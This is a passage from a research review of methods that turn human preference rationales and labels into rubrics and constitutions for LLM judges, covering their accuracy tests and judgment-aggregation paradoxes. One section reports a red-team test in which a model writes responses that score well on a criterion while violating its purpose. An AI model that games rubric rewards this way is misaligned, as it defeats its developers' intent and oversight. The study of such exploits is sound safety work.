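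The pipeline then averages the embeddings in each cluster, takes the five principles nearest the average, and has a larger model, GPT-4.1, summarise them as one. Inverse Constitutional AI instead picks one principle from each cluster at random. Bell and colleagues also tried summarising whole clusters, but for large clusters the result was sometimes an overlong principle that listed everything. Using only five principles avoids this, but if the outline principle is the sixth nearest in its cluster, none of its wording reaches the summary. Suppose instead that it is among the five, and the summary is "Give the user a clear outline of the steps."

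Finally, a language model applies this summary to the original comparisons. It picks the response that fits the principle better, or answers that the principle is not relevant. The score is

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

If the outline principle is relevant to 200 comparisons and matches the annotators' choice in 130 of them, its plain accuracy is 65% and its score is 130/209, or about 0.62. A principle that is relevant to ten comparisons and correct in all of them scores 10/19, or about 0.53. The constant 9 in the denominator keeps principles that are almost never relevant from scoring highly.

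This last step partly undoes the benefit of the rationales. The rationales determine which principles are candidates, but this step ranks them only by how well they match the annotators' choices. A principle that came from a misreading, or from a remark unrelated to the choice, can therefore outscore the annotators' real reason if it happens to match more of their choices.

### Adding values from a survey

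Half of the principles in the final list come from rationales, and the other half come from the PRISM survey statements. A model splits each survey statement into separate principles. Bell and colleagues then apply *proportionally fair clustering*, which gives any large enough group of similar statements its own representative. They chose this method to keep less common values, and aimed for each cluster to represent at least three statements.

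Survey statements come without a pair of responses, so they can't be tested on how well they predict preferences. The pipeline instead ranks their clusters by how close the members are to the centre, as a rough sign of consensus. This favours values that people express in similar words. "Be honest" has fewer paraphrases than "take my circumstances into account", so it would probably form a tighter cluster even if equal numbers of people wanted each.

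The top five principles from each source make up a constitution of ten. One is to give clear, detailed, step-by-step instructions, and the explainer rationale most likely falls under it. Another is to prefer natural expression to "rigid structural constraints", which would favor the other explainer reply. The constitution doesn't weight or rank its principles, so a judge comparing the two replies could cite either one. A third principle is to show "a high level of intelligence and knowledge", which would be hard for any judge to check.

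### What the surveys found

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people in the United States, 51 of whom read two constitutions in random order. One was the new constitution. The team had made the other from the same HelpSteer2 data with Inverse Constitutional AI, using only labels.

| Question | Preferred the new constitution | Preferred the label-only one | Tie | Win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
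| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| For governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Acceptable to a diverse public | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

The preference for personal use is clear even though the sample is small and the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. Only about half of the participants favoured the new constitution on the last two questions, so those win rates are less impressive than they look.

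The other 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each list, on five-point scales, without seeing a whole constitution. In these ratings the advantage disappeared, and the label-only principles averaged slightly higher on all nine questions. On personal agreement, for example, they averaged 4.57 and the new principles 4.44. Most of the gaps were within the margin of error. The clearest exception was fairness, where the label-only principles averaged 4.33 and the new ones 4.08.

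Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Another, plainer explanation is that almost nobody objects to a principle like "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", so single principles all score near the top of the scale, but people can see what is missing when they compare the lists side by side. The label-only constitution has ten variations on clear, detailed, relevant answers and nothing about truth, harm or bias. Accuracy was the reason people gave most often for their preference, in 37% of the answers about personal use, yet the principle on factual information ranked only tenth of the twenty when people rated it alone.

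The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about the value of rationales. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. HelpSteer2 annotators hardly ever wrote about these themes, but PRISM participants often did, so the survey half of the list could account for most of the result. The two pipelines also clustered and summarised their principles differently, which is another possible cause.

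A second experiment has the same problem. The team trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model with the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. One of the new principles is to avoid false or harmful information, so one would expect fewer harmful answers wherever that principle came from.

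A cleaner test would leave out PRISM and run the same pipeline on HelpSteer2 twice, once with the rationales and once without. Adding the survey principles to both lists would then show whether the rationales contribute anything beyond general values.

### AutoLibra: splitting feedback into points

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) condenses comments on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as browsing a website or planning a trip. Each comment concerns one complete run of an agent. In one set of 197 runs, the comments came from the people who had used the agent. For most of the other sets, five of the paper's authors wrote the comments, with instructions to name specific good or bad behaviour and avoid general praise. They needed less than five minutes per run.

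A language model splits each comment into points and finds the part of the run that each point refers to. It records each point as a behaviour, a comment and a sign (positive or negative). For example, one user said that the agent had produced a consistent travel itinerary but froze for the last couple of minutes. The model turns this into a positive point, tied to the agent's work on a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives, and a negative point about the freezing. Most comments contain one or two points.

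The next step groups the points into criteria, which the paper calls metrics. Zhu and colleagues first tried statistical clustering on embeddings, but it mostly grouped points by task similarity. Bell and colleagues may have avoided this by removing task details before computing embeddings. AutoLibra instead gives all the points to a language model and instructs it to group only very similar behaviours, without limiting a group to one website or character.

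A group can contain both praise and criticism. For example, a remark that an agent was quick to write and run a script belongs with a complaint about freezing, because both are about responsiveness. George Kelly designed his repertory grid to elicit both ends of a contrast for much the same reason. Each finished criterion has a definition, a list of good examples and a list of bad ones. Without the examples, the criteria matched up to 30% fewer of the points in the user comments.

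### Coverage and redundancy

To check a set of criteria, an LLM judge marks each run as good, bad or not applicable on every criterion. Another model then compares these verdicts with the points that people made about the same run. A point matches a verdict only if both concern the same thing and have the same sign. Two measures follow:

coverage = points with a matching verdict / all points

redundancy = good or bad verdicts with no matching point / all good or bad verdicts

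Suppose the judge marks the travel agent as good on content, bad on responsiveness and good on initiative. Both of the user's points match a verdict, so coverage is 100%. One of the three verdicts matches neither point, so redundancy is 33%. If the judge had marked responsiveness as good, coverage would fall to 50% and redundancy would rise to 67% with the same criteria. Coverage therefore depends on the judge as well as on the criteria.

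The name "redundancy" is slightly misleading, because the measure counts verdicts on matters that nobody raised, not overlap between criteria. People who write one or two points about a long run leave out most of what they saw, and a criterion about privacy could look redundant for months before it caught a serious leak.

Zhu and colleagues use both measures to choose the number of criteria. They generate 20 sets with between 4 and 13 criteria, keep those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and pick the least redundant. They then repeat the search around that set's size until the result stops changing, usually within three rounds. Coverage stopped improving at about six to ten criteria. The best sets covered 60% of the points for agents in simulated social situations and 88% for two groups of web agents.

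Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on held-out runs. This is encouraging, but the held-out fifth of a 100-run dataset contains perhaps 20 to 40 annotators' remarks, so a five-point gap is only one or two remarks. For the social agents, even the best set of criteria missed two in every five remarks.

People checked three of the automated steps, using 40 cases from each of five datasets. They fully agreed with 95% of the split comments, 92% of the judge's verdicts and 90% of the matches. If the errors were independent, all three steps would be right about 79% of the time. Nobody checked the grouping, because working through more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. Grouping is the step that condenses the points, and the only evidence for it is indirect and comes from coverage figures that language models calculated.

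The team also compared the criteria with categories that experts had drawn up. For web agents, AutoLibra divided the experts' broad category "navigation stuck" into four more specific problems, such as poor recovery from errors. It found no criterion for failing to interpret what was on the screen, which the experts had blamed for 25% of failures. The annotators had read the runs as text and had not seen the screen.

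Two of the researchers used the criteria to improve an agent that plays a puzzle game. They rewrote its instructions, aiming only at better scores on the criteria, and its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% over three rounds. They added criteria as new faults appeared and kept the old ones, much as programmers keep old tests. However, they did not compare this method with simply reading the comments and fixing the problems described, so some of the gain may have come from the comments themselves rather than from condensing them into criteria.

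Most of the method would work on rationales that compare two responses. These are no harder to split into points, but each point has to record which response is better instead of being marked positive or negative. For example, "Response 2 is less snarky" means only that Response 2 is better than Response 1 in this respect, not that it is good, so a matching verdict would also have to compare the two.

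Coverage would be especially useful here because, unlike accuracy on the labels, it can show whether a rubric captures the annotator's reason. A rubric that rewards detail predicts the annotator's choice in the flurk comparison but fails to cover the remark about dismissiveness. However, coverage would weight every point equally, so a passing remark would count as much as the reason that decided the choice.

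### Revising a rubric until it predicts the comments

The methods so far build a list of criteria and then measure it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, Sakana AI, May 2026) uses the errors to rewrite the list. A language model drafts a rubric from margin comments that experts have attached to particular passages of a document. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and includes some examples.

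A model then receives a document, a highlighted passage and the rubric, predicts the expert's comment, and lists the criteria it used. An LLM judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the real comment at the same level of detail. Another model revises the rubric using the prediction, the real comment, the judge's explanation and the criteria involved. It can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, or merge two that overlap. After ten rounds, the team keeps the version that did best on a separate set of documents and tests it on a third set.

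The method was tested on nine tasks. Two used comments that people wrote on research proposals and student essays. For the other seven, a language model wrote documents and comments to fit existing rubrics. The averages below for these two groups come from the published scores for each task.

| | Two tasks with real comments | Seven constructed tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 5.49 | 2.16 | 2.90 |
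| First draft of the rubric | 5.88 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| After revision | 6.07 | 4.60 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the first draft, and revision added only 0.27 on average. Giving the model three similar past comments instead of a rubric scored 3.97, so the condensed criteria were more useful than a few raw examples. The gain was about four times as large on the constructed tasks as on the real ones. This is expected, because every constructed comment was based on a rubric that the method only had to recover, while a real reviewer may have reasons that don't fit on a short list. For research proposals, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.30 over five runs.

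The revised rubrics are still informative. The one for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine. The original five all described faults, such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. The revision added three more faults (misplaced content, unclear wording and literature reviews that merely list papers) and one criterion for things done well.

On the six constructed tasks with a single reference rubric, an LLM judge rated how much of the reference the learned rubric included. Revision raised this rating by 1.17 points out of 10, but more than half of the total gain came from one task, on health. The rating for avoiding unnecessary criteria fell by 0.19.

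Yoshida and colleagues also had a model revise deliberately poor drafts. After three rounds, the drafts met 3.41 more of the reference criteria than before without a rubric, 4.03 more with the initial rubric and 4.30 more with the revised one. A model asked to improve a bad text will fix many obvious faults without a rubric, which leaves less for the rubric to add.

The evaluation relies on an LLM judge, and the authors say its agreement with people in this setting still needs checking. The prediction task is also easier than real reviewing, because the model always receives a passage that an expert chose to comment on and never has to recognize that a passage needs no comment. A criterion that would flag half the document therefore isn't penalized as long as it produces the right comment on the highlighted passage. This may explain why revision was better at adding criteria than at keeping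 unnecessary ones out.

Preference data would partly remove this difficulty, since the annotator has to choose between two whole responses. A model could use the rubric to predict both the choice and the rationale, and the rubric would be revised if either prediction was wrong. An irrelevant criterion would then visibly worsen the predictions whenever it favoured the response the annotator rejected.

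## Tests of whether criteria predict preferences

Most tests of criteria are simpler than that, because they predict only the choice. Researchers build the criteria on some comparisons and hold others back. A language model then applies the criteria to the held-back comparisons, and the researchers count how often it picks the response people preferred:

held-out accuracy = correct predictions / all held-out comparisons

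Random guessing scores 50%. The best possible score is usually well below 100%, because people disagree. If annotators side with the majority 80% of the time, a rubric that always predicted the majority view would still get 20% of their labels wrong.

The most useful baseline for a model's accuracy with the criteria is its accuracy without them. Developers have already trained language models on people's preferences, so a model often picks the popular response without any criteria. Only the gain in accuracy from adding the criteria is evidence that they help predict preferences.

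### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A high score means that a particular model can reproduce the annotators' choices by applying the criteria. The annotators may still have chosen for other reasons. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method developed by Findeis and colleagues, infers principles from preference labels alone. They tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. It applied to 97.1% of them and matched the voters' choice in 57.1% of those cases. Presumably few voters meant to reward excessive length. They may have liked the extra detail, or longer responses may have come from better models.

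Findeis and colleagues warn against reading a principle that favours length as the annotators' reasoning. They still consider it worth knowing about, because a reward model trained on the same labels could also learn to favour length.

Very different principles can also predict preferences equally well, in which case accuracy alone gives no reason to believe one set over another. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several models infer principles from the same PRISM comparisons. DeepSeek v3.1's principles predicted held-out preferences with 65.7% accuracy, and GPT-4o mini's with 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern and considered relationships, while GPT-4o mini's favoured responses that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice on cash flow.

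Researchers can check inferred principles directly only if they know the rules behind the choices. Findeis and colleagues created such a case with 30 artificial comparisons and three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 86.7% of the choices with the inferred principles and 37.8% without them, and the principles were often close to the real rules. The team inferred and tested the principles on the same 30 comparisons, so this was not a held-out test, but it does show that the method can recover simple rules that a model would not guess.

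Most of that success depended on checking the candidate principles against the labels. When the team picked from the candidates at random instead, accuracy fell to 51.7%. A language model can easily propose plausible reasons for a choice, but many of those reasons are wrong.

### A judge with no principles

Findeis and colleagues also measured how accurately the judge predicted real preferences when given no principles. They used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each of 648 comparisons. In each of six runs, they inferred principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on another 65.

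| What the judge used | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 64.9% | 72.6% |
| Principles inferred from people's choices | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| Principles the judge wrote itself for each pair | 67.2% | 69.1% |

The inferred principles helped the weaker model slightly and made the stronger one worse. Each comparison accounts for about 1.5 percentage points in this small test set, so neither difference is large. In the last row, which is more informative, the judge generated principles for each pair before choosing, without seeing any human preferences, and did about as well as with principles inferred from people's choices.

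The prompts explain part of GPT-4o's loss. The judge with inferred principles was told to choose at random whenever none of them applied. If it obeyed, it would be right only half the time on those pairs, while a judge without principles could use its own knowledge of what people like. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o focused on the short list of principles even where it would otherwise have had a more nuanced view.

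The researchers did not expect much improvement on AlpacaEval, because its preferences are close to those the models already have. To test the opposite case, they reversed every label. GPT-4o's accuracy without principles was then 26.9%, and principles inferred from the reversed labels raised it to 66.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 35.9% to 39.5%, so it could hardly follow principles that contradicted its own preferences.

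Two groups of PRISM participants provide a more realistic example. Participants born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than other people did. On 30 comparisons in which they had preferred it, inferred principles raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.3% to 77.2%. On 80 comparisons from a second group, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 61.5%. The team again tested the principles on the comparisons they came from, so the gains are probably too high. Still, criteria plausibly help most when people want something other than what the judge would choose by default.

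### Discovering, applying and combining

Clifford and colleagues predict preferences in three steps. A model discovers principles, a model applies each principle to every new pair, and a rule combines these verdicts into one choice.

Earlier work often gave a judge the whole list of criteria and asked for a verdict, which hid how the criteria were combined. In the flurk comparison, criteria on tone and on naming the unclear terms would favour the long reply, and a criterion on brevity would favour the short one. The list doesn't specify how to combine them. A majority vote would pick the long reply, while a rule that puts brevity first would pick the short one.

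To measure how much this matters, the team kept the principles fixed and changed only the combination rule. They used three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, for 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training comparisons. The table gives average accuracy. Its last column is for principles the team had improved by a method described below.

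| Combination rule | Training comparisons | Held-out comparisons | Held-out, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole list | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees together | 68.8% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

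The majority vote was the most accurate rule on the training comparisons, but its accuracy fell by almost nine points on new ones. The drop is unsurprising because the team had chosen the principles to suit that vote, and many were too narrow to generalise. One principle from AlpacaEval, for example, favoured the response with more specific hashtags. In DeepSeek's run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to only 0.4% of the training comparisons, or about two of 520. The principles averaged 88.0% accuracy on the training comparisons and 59.4% on held-out ones.

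The language model lost only two points, probably because it could ignore irrelevant principles and use its own judgment. It was prompted to judge which response was better overall, based on the principles. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the list. They compared the combination rules only with one another, not with a judge that had no principles, so their results don't show how much. GPT-4o reached 64.1% on AlpacaEval with 30 principles in this study, compared with 72.6% without any in the earlier one. The prompts and test sets differed, but these figures don't suggest that the principles helped.

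The language model and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of held-out comparisons. Each comparison had only two possible answers, so when they disagreed, exactly one was right. The model's overall lead of 3.8 points therefore means that it alone was right on about 15.2% of all comparisons, and the vote alone was right on about 11.4%. The model was right in only 57% of their disagreements. Switching from the vote to the model would change the verdict on more than a quarter of the comparisons for little gain in accuracy.

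The single decision tree did worst, although a tree can in principle represent any combination rule. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) end points to reproduce exactly a majority vote among *d* principles, where *d* is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 end points, but the largest training sets had 800 comparisons. A small tree can use only a few of the principles, which is a disadvantage if people's choices depend on many weak considerations at once.

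### When models read the same principle differently

Models also disagree about single principles, so the combination rule is only one source of disagreement. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six models apply them to the same comparisons. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same response as the better fit only 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, which the detailed results list as the figure for the refined principles.) When a model applied the same principle again, its answers matched 80.5% of the time, even though the team had set the sampling temperature to zero to make answers as repeatable as possible.

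The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, accounts for part of the gap. On average, it agreed with the other models about 66% of the time, while the other models agreed with one another about 75% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, nearly as often as a model agreed with itself. Stronger models might therefore interpret principles more uniformly, but a judge that contradicts itself on one verdict in five is still unreliable for applying a single criterion.

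The prompt may also have let the judge's general preferences affect its verdicts on single principles. It instructed the judge to answer "None" only if a principle truly could not apply and, when uncertain, to choose the response that "fits better overall". A judge could interpret this as allowing it to choose the response it preferred in general. If so, even the majority vote partly reflected those general preferences.

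Principles also lose some of their effect when another model uses them. Findeis and colleagues gave three models the same list of principles, which GPT-4o had inferred from the reversed AlpacaEval labels. GPT-4o reached 70.0%, compared with 58.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 59.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Both Claude models still did much better with the list than without it.

### Refining principles with counterexamples

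Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles before combining them. Their method tests each candidate on up to 100 training comparisons and drops it if it rarely applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If its accuracy is between roughly 55% and 65%, a model rewrites the principle to fix its failures, using examples of where it succeeded and where it failed.

Many of the refined principles contain an exception. One favours concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity or a simplified format. Such exceptions put part of the rule for combining criteria into the principles themselves. They resemble the branches that Dhole and colleagues found missing from weighted sums. A judge no longer has to guess whether to prefer detail or brevity, at least when the user has asked for a short answer.

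Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points and the language model's by 1.0. The two also agreed more often, on 78.4% of comparisons. The majority vote was then almost as accurate as the language model, and a developer can inspect every vote, whereas the model's reasoning is opaque.

Refinement hardly changed agreement between models. When two models both marked a refined principle as applicable, they picked the same response 73.0% of the time. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell slightly, from 82.8% to 80.9%, perhaps because a rule with exceptions is harder to interpret. Refinement therefore made the lists less dependent on the combination rule but no less dependent on the judge.

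### Criteria from other sources

Criteria inferred from preferences should predict preferences better than criteria written without seeing any. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing several methods on the same data. Besides Inverse Constitutional AI, three of the existing methods also use preferences. Auto-Rubric builds a layered rubric from a small number of preference pairs, AutoRule extracts rules from a model's reasoning about preferences, and CritiQ looks for reusable criteria that explain people's judgments of data quality. AgentEval writes criteria from only a description of the task.

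The team's own method, also called PReMISE, has a model list 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each pair and score both responses on them. It then merges similar criteria in several rounds. Unlike methods that rely entirely on similar wording, it merges two criteria only if a model decides that no response could score high on one and low on the other. In one run, it reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711 and selected 20.

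The researchers built rubrics from 1,000 comparisons in each of four datasets and tested them on 3,000 others. The datasets were HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful and harmless responses), an expert subset of Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback. In the main test, a judge read the rubric and chose between two responses. In another test, DeepSeek-V3 scored each response separately on every criterion, and a logistic regression learned weights for the score differences. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

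| Source of the criteria | Judge reads rubric, average of three judges | Judge reads rubric, DeepSeek-V3 | Regression on DeepSeek-V3's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.5% | 67.4% | 60.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| AgentEval (task description only) | 68.2% | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
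| PReMISE, after selection | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.5% |

AgentEval, which used no preferences, came within half a point of the best method, so on general chatbot data a judge gains very little from criteria that reflect the annotators' choices. The choice of judge made a larger difference. When judges gave a direct verdict, Kimi K2.5 was correct about 70% of the time with most of these rubrics, and the smaller Qwen3-32B about 66%. Roy and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B did worse with their selected PReMISE rubric than with no rubric.

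Auto-Rubric has the highest average, but its criteria rarely apply. On UltraFeedback, each criterion applied to an average of 3% of prompts, so an average of about 0.6 of the 20 criteria applied per prompt. The judge must have made many of its correct choices with little or no help from the rubric.

The regression results suggest the same thing. The regression can use only the scores on the criteria, while a judge that reads the rubric can consider anything in the responses. With Inverse Constitutional AI, DeepSeek-V3 was almost seven points more accurate as a judge than the regression on its scores. Some of that gap could come from scoring responses separately instead of comparing them, or from the smaller sample behind the regression. But the gap was only 0.6 points for AgentEval and almost zero for the selected PReMISE rubric, so scoring responses separately does not always reduce accuracy.

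UltraFeedback inflates the regression averages because its labels come from an AI model. The regression on the selected PReMISE rubric reached 82.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 61.5% to 66.9% on the three datasets with human labels. Criteria that a language model writes and applies apparently predict another model's preferences much better than they predict people's.

The first version of PReMISE did worst in the main test because it favoured criteria that often separated the two responses, whether or not people preferred the response that scored higher. Length, for example, separates many pairs, but the longer response may win only about half the time. Removing criteria on which the preferred response did not reliably score higher raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Annotators who write rationales normally say whether a feature made a response better or worse, so criteria derived from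 their rationales should need less of this correction.

A rubric can predict preferences well on ordinary responses and still be unsafe to use as a training reward. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and had another check whether they did both. These attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time against criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI and 29.7% of the time against those from Auto-Rubric, although the two methods differed by only 1.2 points in accuracy. Human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the cases that the checking model had labeled exploits, so these rates are approximate.

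Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for criteria statistically. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. They find features that predict people's choices, then describe those features in words. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One example is "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Annotators seldom mention such formatting in their rationales, so the best predictors could be quite different from the reasons people give.

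Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. Where responses hardly differ in fairness, annotators seldom mention it, and a method that keeps criteria only for how accurately they predict preferences will drop fairness too.

### Training a model on the rationales

All these methods work from labels or task descriptions, so they do not test whether rationales improve predictions. Wang and colleagues tested this directly in 2024 with HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 70B to write an annotator's full justification and end with a sentence stating which response was better, and another to output only the preferred response. They then evaluated both on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs in four categories.

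| Category | Trained on full justifications | Trained on the choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard (good against very good responses) | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 88.1 | 90.0 |

The model did slightly better without people's explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating those explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 general tasks with free-form explanations, and that a larger dataset, another domain or more structured guidance could change the result.

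Other details make the result less discouraging for rationales. The Reasoning category accounts for most of the difference in the average, and explanations of general chatbot responses would not teach a model much about checking a proof or a program. Wang and colleagues consider Chat-Hard the category closest to their data, and there the justifications helped by 2.2 points. A model trained on only the sentence stating the verdict averaged 88.4, so most of the 1.9-point loss occurred without any explanations. Adding them lowered the average by only another 0.3 points.

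Using up to three explanations per pair instead of one also raised the average score from 86.1 to 88.1 and the Chat-Hard score from 71.7 to 82.2. If one annotator mentions tone and another mentions accuracy, the model can learn from both. This is some evidence for collecting several explanations per pair, although the extra examples may have helped simply by giving the model more training data.

The study's highest score, 94.1, came from a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings and the strength of each preference, without rationales. For a developer who only wants an accurate reward, ratings and strengths were a better use of the annotators' time in this study. Wang and colleagues still see a use for the models that write justifications, because the justifications can help a person who makes the final decision.

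*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tests whether people's reasons help to predict their individual choices. A predictor that used the same weights for everyone scored 65.59. Letting the weights vary with the reasons people reported changed the score to 65.54, and the interval for the change ran from −0.36 to 0.24 points. Information about what people said they wanted did not help either. The reasons may have been too general to distinguish one person from another, since almost everyone can say that they want accurate and helpful answers.

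More specific remarks did slightly better in another comparison in the same paper. People's concrete feedback from other conversations, matched to the relevant features of a response, improved the predictions by 0.13 points (interval 0.02 to 0.24). Reported reasons from other conversations changed them by −0.17 points (interval −0.40 to 0.07). The improvement is tiny, but it suggests that condensing feedback can remove useful information when it turns a specific complaint into a general value.

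## What aggregation loses: formal arguments and worked examples

Better data and models would not prevent every loss. Even if annotators always wrote down their real reasons and a perfect judge applied every criterion, a rubric built from those reasons could pick a response that most of the annotators had rejected.

### When every criterion favours the losing response

Three annotators compare responses A and B. All three would prefer A only if it were both more accurate and clearer than B, but they disagree about whether it is.

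| | A is more accurate | A is clearer | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | A |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | B |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | B |
| Majority | yes | yes | B |

A rubric that records the majority view on each of the two criteria, and combines those views by the annotators' own rule, picks A. A direct vote picks B, even though none of the annotators has reasoned badly.

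The pattern comes from law. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In a court of three judges, two may find a valid contract and two may find a breach, while only one finds both. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) discussed this "doctrinal paradox" in *The One and the Many* and proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on whether to count votes on the issues or on the outcome.

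The mismatch can be more extreme with three criteria. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each claim has majority support. Similarly, a rubric with three requirements could pick a response that no annotator preferred.

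The problem also arises under looser requirements. Suppose five annotators use three criteria, and each prefers the response they favour on at least two of them. Three annotators favour A on two criteria and B on the third, and each of them favours B on a different criterion. The other two annotators favour B on all three. B then wins every criterion by three votes to two, but three of the five annotators prefer A overall.

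### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no other voting rule removes the problem entirely. They want the group's verdicts to be complete (it accepts each claim or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). They then set three conditions for the procedure:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of individual views, as long as each person's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
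- **Anonymity:** swapping people's views among them does not change the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No procedure meets all three conditions and always delivers such verdicts. Most of the proof is in the table above. Two annotators accept each of these claims: A is more accurate, A is clearer, and A is not both more accurate and clearer. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support must get the same verdict, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness forces it to accept that A is both more accurate and clearer, which implies that A is more accurate, a claim it has rejected.

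The argument extends to any larger odd number of annotators if we add them in pairs, with one saying yes to both criteria and the other saying no to both. An even number is simpler, because the annotators can split equally on a single claim. The claim and its denial then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

Scoring by rubric violates systematicity because the annotators' views determine the criteria, while a formula determines the overall verdict without counting who preferred which response. List and Pettit consider this a reasonable escape when a group agrees on which claims should come first, but they point out that people often disagree about that. For example, an annotator may be more confident that B is the better response than in any particular reason for preferring it.

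Relaxing the other requirements also has drawbacks. A group can give up completeness and accept a claim only if it gets more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of claims at issue. The claims it accepts are then always consistent. But with two criteria and an overall verdict, k is 3 and a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes, so three annotators would have to be unanimous and many comparisons would have no winner.

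Aggregation doesn't need universal domain if people's views are similar enough in structure. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if people can be ordered from left to right so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority verdicts then match those of the middle person. Annotators who differ only in how demanding they are might be ordered this way, but annotators who notice different faults probably could not.

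### Which vote should count

Whether the rubric or the direct vote is right depends on what the annotators are doing. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro for its food, Jane thinks the ribs are better but wants the bistro because it is nearby, and Lisa wants the ribs for their quality. Patricia and Lisa choose by quality, and Jane and Lisa think the ribs are better, so a majority vote on each reason would send the friends to the rib restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager think it obvious that they should go to the bistro. If annotators are reporting what they like, the same argument favours the direct vote.

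Accuracy is different, because an annotator can be wrong about it. Here Kornhauser and Sager see a possible case for voting on reasons instead of outcomes, but they find neither method to be better in general. Much depends on how sure people are. An annotator who is 70% sure that A is more accurate and 70% sure that it is clearer should be only 49% sure that it is both, if the two judgments are independent. Yes/no verdicts on the criteria leave out this uncertainty, so that annotator would say yes to both and still be right to choose B.

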